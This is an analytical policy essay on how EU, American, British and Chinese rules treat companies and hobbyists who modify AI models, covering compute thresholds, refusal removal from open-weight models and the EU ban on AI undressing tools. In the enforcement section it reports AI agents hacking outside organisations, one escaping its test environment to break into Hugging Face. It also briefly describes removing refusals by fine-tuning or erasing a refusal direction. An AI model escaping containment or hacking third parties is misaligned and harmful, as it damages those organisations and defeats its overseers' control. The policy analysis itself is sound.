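The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems, the finished products that people build around models. A provider is whoever puts either one on the EU market under its own name, for money or for free. The European Commission (2025) explained how it interprets the model rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

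The model rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's rough test is whether a model took more than 10^23 calculations to train and can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models.

According to the European Commission, every model provider must keep technical documentation for regulators and tell app makers what the model can and can't do. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. None of these duties requires a model to refuse harmful requests.

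A developer does not have to keep the technical documentation, inform app makers or appoint a representative if the model's weights are public and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it for free. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. A licence that allows only research, or that makes companies with many users ask for separate permission, does not qualify for the exemption. But the Commission accepts licence terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, so a developer can ban weapons work, for example, and stay exempt.

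If a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the Commission treats the developer, not the hosting site, as the provider. An app maker can become the provider without changing the model, but this is unusual. It happens only when the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution and the app maker builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

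The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add smaller models. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. They must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. All these duties still apply if the provider publishes the model's weights.

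A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the group, but the Commission won't accept the model's safeguards as a reason. A developer therefore can't escape the duties by training a dangerous model to decline dangerous requests. This rule is sensible because people can easily remove refusals.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers what people might do to a model after release. Signatories promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, given how they plan to release the model. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin in case someone circumvents or deactivates the safeguards. After release, they must gather information about the model's effects, and the suggested methods include watching software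 repositories and public forums. They must also let some outside evaluators test the version with the fewest safeguards.

The developer of a closed model can meet these commitments partly with filters and account monitoring. For an open-weight model, the promise about fine-tuning is much harder to keep, because every model in the TamperBench tests became highly harmful under at least one kind of tampering. On a strict reading, a signatory could publish a model's weights only if the risk would still be acceptable after someone removed the model's refusals. OpenAI tried to show roughly this for its own open-weight models in 2025. But the Code doesn't state such a condition, and the word "sufficiently" allows a looser reading.

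If a risk later turns out to be unacceptable, signatories may have to withdraw or recall the model, but this does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

The Code's preamble recognises the importance of cooperating with downstream modifiers, for example by agreeing to share information, but the modifiers themselves make no commitments under it. The Code also covers few companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

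### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Its AI Office can now demand information, test a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market, or fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as a sequence that starts with requests for documents. The Commission prefers to hold technical discussions with the company before using any of these powers.

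The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked outside organisations. In one case, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) writes in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing.

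In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has moved more cautiously than that suggests, and by late November it had sent the two companies further questions. An open letter to the European Council urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission's requests are followed by stronger measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market (described in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

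These cases concern what developers' own models did, so they don't show how the AI Office would treat a modified copy. The office also has few people to look for modified copies. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. The experts who drafted the Code had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, which include many of the open-weight models that people still modify.

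### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier, someone who changes another company's general-purpose model, becomes the provider of the new version. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the modifier used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

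A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations in a training run is

calculations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from counting the work per weight for each token. Running the model takes about two calculations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

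For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.8 × 10^17

which is half a million times less than the threshold.

The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. For ordinary fine-tuning, the test is therefore whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as many tokens as its developer did, which here means more than 5 trillion. The table applies the rule of thumb to several training jobs on the same model. The first row is a generous estimate for an experiment like the one in which Qi and colleagues removed refusals with ten examples. The third row uses as much text as the longest attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

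| Training job | Tokens | Calculations | Distance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples of 1,000 tokens, used ten times each | 100,000 | 4.8 × 10^15 | 50 million times |
| Small fine-tuning job | 10 million | 4.8 × 10^17 | 500,000 times |
| Long attack to restore filtered knowledge | 300 million | 1.4 × 10^19 | About 17,000 times |
| A third of the original training | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | At the threshold |

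Erasing the refusal direction doesn't even appear in the table, because it takes no further training.

A large commercial project can cross the threshold. If Cursor did about three quarters of the computing behind Composer 2, as a Cursor executive said, it used about three times as much as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then probably be the provider of the modified model in the EU. The rule may therefore cover a company that improved a coding tool but no one who publishes an uncensored model.

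If modifiers don't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the normal threshold with a third of 10^25 calculations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. In the example, this fallback is about a seventh of the normal threshold, but the 10-million-token job would still use about 70,000 times less computing than the fallback.

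### Why the Commission set the bar so high

The Commission argues that a modification on this scale will probably change the model significantly and use a lot of new data, which makes new documentation and a new copyright policy worthwhile. It adds that if the original model has systemic risk, the first developer can't reasonably be expected to foresee what such a large change will do. The Commission thinks smaller modifications don't justify the burden, and it wants most businesses to be able to adapt models without taking on a developer's duties. It admits that few modifications currently meet the threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

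It made the threshold relative for fairness. Training a large model on a given amount of text takes more computing than training a small one on the same text, so a fixed threshold would treat equivalent changes differently. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes an earlier draft, from April 2025, that used fixed thresholds and set the one for an ordinary model at a third of 10^22 calculations. Further training of the example model would have reached that threshold after about 70 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. The small fine-tuning job would still have fallen short by a factor of about 7,000.

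The main objection is that computing power is a poor measure of how much safety a model has lost. It may be a fair guide to how much the model has learned, but removing refusals takes almost no computing power. A company that trains a model on trillions of tokens of legal documents could leave the model's refusals largely intact and still become a provider.

The threshold in the guidelines is only an indication, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could therefore decide that removing a leading model's refusals is such a change, however little computing it took. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also notes that other criteria could make a change significant. But the Commission tells the public that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of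 the original computing. A modifier who relied on that statement would have a reasonable defence.

Lowering the threshold would achieve little for ordinary models. A modifier who becomes a provider only has to document the modification and the data used for it, so the maker of an uncensored model might comply by publishing a short summary of that data. The change would matter more for models with systemic risk, because the modifier would have to notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. Someone who had removed the refusals on purpose could hardly reduce the risks without putting safeguards back. However, the Commission would still have to find the person, and the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who uploads a model for free may fall outside it.

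### Who answers for smaller changes

If a company lightly fine-tunes a model and puts it into a chatbot under its own brand, the company is the provider of the chatbot but not of the model, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by another law firm. The company then has any duties the Act attaches to systems, which since December 2026 have included a ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images. The original developer keeps the duties for the model.

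Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who has to account for the change to the model. The implication is that the original developer remains responsible for a change it didn't make, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. The guidelines also leave open whether several small modifications by the same company count together towards the threshold.

A developer can't easily track such changes, because the Act doesn't oblige modifiers to report them. App makers, by contrast, have a right to complain to the AI Office about a developer. Orrick advises developers to write the missing duties into their contracts, including prompt reports of any fine-tuning, a right to inspect the customer's work, and compensation if the customer's breach leads to a fine. This could work with a paying customer but is poorly suited to a model that anyone can download, since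 a licence with many such conditions might no longer count as open source and the developer doesn't know who most of the users are.

### American state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These developers must publish a report before or when they release such a model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

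Under SB 53, a developer that substantially modifies its own model has to publish a new report, and its later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold of 10^26 calculations. But a person becomes a "frontier developer" only by using that much computing themselves, and the 10-million-token job in the example is about 200 million times too small to qualify. Making a model available for others to copy and modify counts as releasing it, so the original developer has to report before or when it publishes the weights. Someone who then removes the model's refusals doesn't have to report anything.

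New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The act applies to the companies that train the largest models, so it also does not cover people who make small changes to a model they have downloaded.

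Both laws might still affect modified copies indirectly. A developer that has to explain publicly how it manages catastrophic risk may find it awkward to publish weights without first testing what happens when someone removes the safeguards. But that depends on what the developer chooses to put in its framework.

### Federal access before release

The federal government has no comparable statute, but in 2026 it began to intervene before companies release their models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The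 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

It isn't publicly known whether the Trump administration's AI testing framework deals with modified copies of models. The Information reports that the government would not release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Testing before release could be especially valuable for an open-weight model, because the weights can't be kept private afterward. It would help most if the testers also removed the model's refusals, which American testers did not do when they examined GLM-5.2.

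American rules have a limited effect on open-weight models because the strongest ones are Chinese. Export controls can stop an American company from offering a model abroad, but they give the US government no control over a model that a Chinese company has already published.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying the controlled models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through a website, an app or an API. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

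The draft exempts technology that is already public through an open-source release or a research paper, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

A Chinese developer might therefore need permission before it publishes the weights of a future model. That could let the government delay a release or ask for better safeguards, although the draft is meant to control exports, not to set a safety standard. The requirement would not affect GLM-5.3 or any other model that is already public. China also could not easily enforce a licence condition against someone in another country who downloads a model and modifies it.

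The table shows which actors each set of rules binds. It leaves out the EU's separate rules for systems.

| Rules | Original developer | Fine-tuner | Hosting site | App maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes, with extra duties for systemic risk | Only after a significant change, usually more than a third of the original computing | Not for models that others upload | Only if the developer excluded the EU, or if the app maker changes the model significantly |
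| California's SB 53 | Yes, above 10^26 calculations; the framework duty also depends on revenue | Only if its own training passes 10^26 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers only | Not for small changes to another company's model | No | No |
| US federal access before release | Developers of leading models; voluntary on paper | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
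| China's draft export controls | If it exports a listed technology from China | If it exports a listed technology from China | Unclear | Not for offering foreigners access through an app or API |

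## Laws aimed at apps, platforms and users

The rules for AI models mostly bind whoever trained a model rather than the people who change it afterwards. Laws on sexual deepfakes instead apply to people who offer an undressing tool, publish a fake picture or, in some countries, make one, regardless of who trained the model. The newest of these laws, an EU ban, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

### What the EU banned

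The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act. The European Commission had not proposed the ban. The law firm Cuatrecasas' guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, traces the ban to the negotiating position that national governments adopted in March 2026, two months after people used Grok to undress women on X.

The ban covers two kinds of AI system. One makes or alters realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent. The other makes child sexual abuse material. The ban on the second kind has a narrow exception where national law gives someone a right to make such material, for example to investigate a crime or test a system's safeguards.

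A fake counts as realistic if it credibly shows the person's face, voice or body, even if the body looks nothing like their real one. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies don't count. Neither do partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, which excludes many of the bikini pictures that people made with Grok in January. Exposed buttocks count as intimate parts, so some of those pictures might qualify, but a picture of a woman in an ordinary swimsuit probably would not.

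An exception also covers editing pictures that are already intimate. A tool may change the background or the brightness, as long as it does not expose more of the body or change the nature of the sexual activity. The maker of a face-swap app might try to use this exception, arguing that putting a colleague's face on a stranger's nude photograph exposes no more of the body than the original did. The argument looks weak, because the new picture shows a different identifiable person naked without that person's consent. But the wording doesn't settle the point, which matters for the many face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues found would complete such a swap.

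### What a regulator has to prove

The ban treats providers, who put a system on the market, differently from deployers, who use one under their own authority. A provider breaks it in either of two situations:

- making the banned material is the system's intended purpose; or
- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that someone can get "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

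A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A designer who uses an unsafe image editor for advertisements does not break it, and neither does someone who generates a nude picture by accident.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "adequate". The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material and correct misuse that people observe or report. The European Parliament and Council describe a softer standard in the preamble, where safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The two standards could give different answers. Suppose users of a popular image editor try to make such material 100,000 times in a month, and its filter stops 99 per cent of attempts. A thousand pictures would still get through, so the filter would greatly reduce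 the amount of material but would hardly prevent it reliably.

The preamble lists measures that could count, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. These cover almost every kind of safeguard a developer or app maker can install, but no particular measure is compulsory, so a provider can choose what suits its system.

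The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces draft guidelines on interpreting the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The ban therefore took effect before the guidelines were final. The final version will probably be non-binding, like the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices.

### Undressing apps and unfiltered editors

An app that advertises undressing is the easiest case, because the banned material is its purpose. Its maker could reply that the app is only for people who have agreed to be undressed. Such an app can be lawful, but under the preamble it should have a way to reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. A checkbox for the uploader records only the uploader's claim. Even if a court accepted the maker's stated purpose, the maker would still have to show that its safeguards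 were adequate.

A general image editor without filters has many innocent purposes, so a regulator would have to use the second test. AI Forensics found several popular image-editing models that would undress a woman on request. If a company put one of those models into an editor without a filter, a tester could easily show that the result was foreseeable, repeatable and required no modification. The company's best defence would be to add a filter before the editor was tested.

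The ban's main advantage over the AI Act's rules for models is that it has no computing threshold and an app maker can't defend itself by saying that another company trained the model. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that someone who removes the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the modified system, which is treated as a new product.

### Open models and their add-ons

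The text is least clear about an open image model that cannot make convincing nudes until someone adds a small file to it. The developer who published the model, the person who made the file and the user who combined them may be three different people.

Whether the ban covers the developer depends largely on whether installing the add-on is a "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. Training an add-on from pictures might well be significant, but loading a ready-made one can take a few clicks. If significance depends on how easy the modification is, the ban could cover a developer because strangers have made its model easy to misuse. If it depends on how much the system's abilities change, the developer is probably safe. The second reading seems better, since the article refers to the system's own design, training and capabilities, and someone else's add-on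 is none of these.

Published weights may not be an AI system in the first place. The ban covers systems, not models, so on a literal reading it doesn't apply to weights alone or to an add-on, which can't even run by itself.

Two passages in the preamble suggest otherwise. One lists safeguards that include cleaning training data and training a model to refuse, which only someone who trains models can do. The other says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how a provider distributes a system, and gives open-source releases as an example. So lawmakers expected the ban to affect at least some open releases. But the passage may refer only to complete programs released as open source, with weights and interface together.

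A reader can easily arrive at both answers, as Alexandersson (2026) does in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital rights group. He writes that it is not obvious that the ban covers distributing weights, but soon afterwards writes that anyone who makes an add-on for undressing people and shares it in the EU is breaking the law. The second statement is probably right if the add-on comes inside a working tool. If it is shared as a bare file, its legal status will be unclear until the Commission or a court decides.

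Even if weights count as a system, sharing them may not count as placing them on the market. As with the rules for models, a hobbyist who gives an add-on away may escape because the supply isn't commercial. The phrase also covers only the first supply on the EU market, so a person who re-uploads somebody else's undressing tool may escape too. A regulator could argue that repackaging the tool makes it a new product, but that argument is harder to make for a plain copy.

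### The hosting site and the private user

A site that hosts the add-on is in a stronger legal position than the person who made it. The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Storing someone else's file is not obviously any of these. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a clause that preserves the liability rules of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under those rules, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that users upload if it doesn't know about the material and acts promptly once it does.

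A complaint about a particular add-on could therefore force a site to act if the add-on is illegal, which raises again the unsettled question of whether weights count as a system. That question mostly disappears when the site runs a finished undressing tool for a user, as Hugging Face does with Spaces, because a tool with an interface is plainly a system. The user who built it would be the provider, and Hugging Face would have to take it down after a valid complaint or risk losing its protection.

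The ban probably does not cover a private person who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph, although Alexandersson says that such a person breaks it directly. The ban on use applies to a "deployer", and the AI Act's definition of that word excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity. A photographer who made such pictures for a client would be a deployer.

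National criminal law may still apply to the private user, and the regulation expressly leaves criminal prosecution open. Alexandersson lists Swedish offences such as unlawful breach of privacy, defamation and child pornography. Outcomes for victims can vary greatly between countries, particularly if the user makes a picture but never shares it.

### Fines and the first days of enforcement

A large company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An undressing site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000. That might be less than the site earns in a month, so an order to stop would matter much more than the fine.

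National authorities enforce most of the ban. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok on X meets both conditions, so the AI Office would handle a repeat of the January scandal, while a national authority would handle a case against a small site running someone else's model.

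Some countries aren't ready to enforce the EU's ban on AI nudification tools. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency is responsible for enforcement and has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to Köver. Ireland's AI Office was only five months old when the ban took effect. People can also complain to an authority or go directly to court.

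On the first day of the ban, Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The only site that appeared to be down operated under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A count taken on the first morning is little evidence of what regulators will achieve in a year, but the sites' operators had known about the ban since July and evidently didn't expect immediate trouble.

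The same investigation tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites' main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent.

None of those results technically broke the ban, because it protects only identifiable people and the woman in the picture did not exist. It is very unlikely that all the sites recognised her as artificial and would have rejected a real photograph, but an operator could raise the point in court. Mantzarlis therefore suggests that regulators need either full access to how the sites process pictures or legal protection for tests with donated photographs of real people. A volunteer could consent to the test without the site knowing, and the site's failure to ask for proof of consent would then be good evidence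 against it.

### Pressure on app stores and search engines

Undressing sites depend on companies that are much easier to find than the sites' operators. Mantzarlis reports that the sites relied on mainstream firms such as Google and Cloudflare, which provides protection and other services to websites. At least two of the sites sent pictures to a model they labelled Qwen. Alibaba cannot control downloaded copies of its Qwen models, but a company that keeps an undressing site online could stop serving it.

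On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act. It asked how they had assessed the risk that their services spread undressing apps and what they were doing to prevent it, including for minors. Mantzarlis had just found advertisements on Meta's platforms for the business behind one of the sites. The questions are a request for information, not a finding that anyone broke the law.

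This could achieve more than pursuing the apps individually. So far Apple and Google have mostly removed undressing apps after outsiders reported them. A duty to look for such apps would shift the work of finding them to the companies that run the stores. It would not affect websites that don't use an app store, so Google Search may be the more important of the services the Commission questioned.

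*Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), shows how much search engines matter. The researchers looked up all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites known for deepfake pornography or similar material. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with such material, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The sites hosted manipulated sexual pictures of eight women. Much more often, they had a page or a search record with the member's name but no picture.

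For 22 members, the researchers found "gateway" pages that showed the person's portrait or biography beside links to undressing tools. The ban does not cover these pages because they aren't AI systems. Search engines also kept records of pages for 26 members after the sites had gone. Shultz and colleagues want the law extended to gateway pages and to the misuse of open-weight models. They also want search engines to drop every result for a domain once the authorities have seized it, and app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to be required to check whom they serve.

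Payment companies may be the most effective of these, as Civitai's ban on models of real people suggests. The Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) says Visa, Mastercard and Google should stop profiting from undressing sites, but such a boycott would not stop free tools.

### American and British laws

The United States and Britain have mainly made laws against people's conduct. The table lists the most relevant ones and describes the British tool offence as the government first proposed it.

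| Law | Whom it binds | What has to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act (2025), criminal part | Anyone who publishes an intimate image online | Knowing publication without the consent of an identifiable person; for an AI-made image of an adult, also that the publisher intended harm or caused it |
| Take It Down Act, removal part | Websites and apps that carry users' posts | Failure to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request |
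| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, for England and Wales | Anyone who makes an intimate image of an adult or asks for one | Intent, no consent, and no reasonable belief in consent |
| Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025 | Anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a tool for child abuse images | That someone made or adapted the tool for that use |

The American Take It Down Act does not ban undressing tools. People can run one or make pictures with it without breaking the law, as long as nobody publishes the results. The act is most useful once a picture is circulating. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove reported pictures within 48 hours, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat a failure to do so as an unfair business practice. EU law has no fixed deadline of this kind, which Shultz and colleagues consider a weakness. They note that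 Britain has also adopted a 48-hour rule. But these deadlines start only when someone reports a picture, and a victim may not know the picture exists.

British law covers more of what the EU ban leaves out. Private users in England and Wales commit an offence if they make an intimate deepfake of an adult, even if they keep it on a home computer. The offence concerning abuse images, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, was drafted to cover electronic information as well as complete programs. An add-on file made to produce such images would fit this wording, and a prosecutor would not have to show that it was a "system" or that anyone had placed it on a market. In January 2026 the government said it would use the same bill to outlaw tools for digitally undressing people.

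Police can enforce a law against possession only after they learn that someone has the file. A model on a private computer is much harder to discover than a website anyone can visit.

### Suits against the operators

Lawsuits have produced some of the clearest results so far. In August 2024 the city attorney of San Francisco, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular undressing sites under California's law on unfair competition. The city argued that the businesses were unlawful because they helped people break existing laws on deepfake pornography and child abuse images, so it did not need a special law against such tools. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop.

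That is a better result than the EU's first morning, though it took ten months. But a site that blocks visitors from California stays open to everyone else, and $100,000 is a modest sum for a popular site. Meta brought a different kind of suit in Hong Kong in June 2025, to stop the company behind one undressing app from advertising on its platforms. A win would protect Meta's users from the advertisements but would not close the app.

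In November 2025 the British regulator Ofcom fined the operator of an undressing site £50,000 because it had not checked that its visitors were adults. The case shows that a regulator can sometimes find and punish such an operator. But the operator was fined under a rule meant to keep children from seeing pornography. It could have complied by adding an age check, which would not have protected the people in the pictures.

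### Objections to the EU ban

Many people who run undressing tools are anonymous or live outside the EU. The ban applies to them if they offer the tool in the EU, but an authority can't easily collect a fine from someone it can't identify. The one site that disappeared was subject to the law of an EU country, which fits the difficulty of enforcing the ban abroad or against anonymous operators, although a single site is weak evidence. Pressure on app stores, search engines and payment companies partly addresses this difficulty, because those companies have offices, assets and reputations in Europe.

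Closed sites and apps can also return under new names. Some of the undressing sites that Gibson and colleagues studied also supplied other businesses, so one supplier may serve many brands. A regulator could disable all of them for a while by closing that supplier. If the brands instead run an open-weight model on rented machines, the regulator has no such supplier to close and must find each new site separately. The operators would still lose customers and search rankings through repeated closures.

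Supporters don't claim that the ban will end the abuse. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the ban, says that victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding a picture, and that the ban would stop the abuse "at source". This is realistic for app makers who can install a filter and want to keep doing business in Europe. It is less realistic for people who have downloaded the weights, because the source is then a file on their own computer.

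Vague standards are a greater problem for legitimate companies than for the undressing sites, whose operators know what they sell. A small firm with a general image editor has to guess how good its filter must be. The final guidelines could help by giving test methods and examples, but if they set an exact failure rate, companies may do only enough to meet it.

Alexandersson fears that uncertainty and heavy fines will make companies block too much. A tool generally can't detect whether the person in a photograph has consented, so the safest choice for a provider is to refuse all realistic nudity. That would stop an adult performer from editing her own pictures and could obstruct some artists and doctors. The regulation allows consensual pictures, unrealistic art and medical simulations, but it doesn't oblige companies to let users make them.

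The ban also has no exception for satire. It covers a realistic naked picture of a politician even if the picture makes a political point, but not a crude cartoon of the same scene. The European Parliament and Council defend the restriction on free expression as narrow and proportionate. That defence is fairly strong for satire, because a cartoonist can make the point without a convincing fake. It is weaker for consensual work, where someone may lose a lawful tool only because its maker can't easily verify consent.

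## Should developers answer for what others do to their models?

A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and gives the result away falls outside most of the rules that the EU and the American states have written so far. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want the original developer to answer for part of what happens next. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer that publishes a model's weights can foresee that other people will remove its safeguards.
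2. The developer can reduce the resulting risk at a reasonable cost.
3. Victims and regulators often can't reach the people who removed the safeguards.
4. The developer should therefore bear part of the duty to prevent the harm or pay for it.

### What a developer can foresee

Developers can hardly claim to be surprised when people remove their models' safeguards. Researchers removed a model's refusals for less than twenty cents in 2023, and users had published thousands of uncensored models by early 2026. Before OpenAI released its open-weight models, it trained one of them to be dangerous to see what an attacker could achieve.

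A carmaker also knows that some buyers will drive drunk, and nobody blames it for their crashes. Knowing that somebody will misuse a product is different from knowing who will do it or how. But foreseeability in negligence law usually depends only on whether a careful person would have foreseen that kind of harm. The premise is therefore strong for harms developers already test for, such as cyberattacks, but weak for those they could not have foreseen. Before 2025, for example, no developer could have been expected to know that training a model on insecure code might lead it to recommend enslaving humans.

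### What counts as a reasonable cost

A well-known test in American negligence law, from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. In symbols, a precaution is worth taking if

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where B is its cost, L is the size of the harm, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of the harm without and with the precaution. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of leading to $500 million of damage. A precaution that halves this chance is worth up to $2.5 million. If attackers can easily undo the precaution, it may lower the chance only to 0.99 per cent, and then it is worth no more than $50,000.

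Developers can object that most safeguards in published weights are of the second sort, because people can remove them cheaply. The only sure precaution would be to withhold the weights, but that would also eliminate every benefit of publishing them.

However, a duty to take reasonable care doesn't require a developer to make safeguards impossible to remove. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a model for its worst possible misuse before release, including after someone has deliberately retrained it. They also recommend filtering the training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to remove at present. O'Brien and colleagues' filter took little compute, so these measures look practical for weapons-related science. They would do much less to prevent sexual images, which a modified model can easily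 learn to make.

### People out of reach

It seems unfair to make a developer pay for what others do to its model just because the developer is easy to find. A crowbar's maker doesn't have to pay for a burglary when the burglar escapes. Many people who remove safeguards or profit from their removal are also easy to find. For example, 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to such models at published prices. Other users made 73 repackaged copies of the model it had commissioned.

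The comparison with the crowbar is incomplete, though, because a model developer may be able to hinder misuse easily, while a crowbar's maker has no easy way to hinder burglary. The difficulty of holding other people responsible is a reason to hold the developer responsible only if the developer could clearly have done something useful. Even then, it supports only a back-up duty, under which anyone who modified the model and can be identified answers before the developer does.

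### Someone else's deliberate wrong

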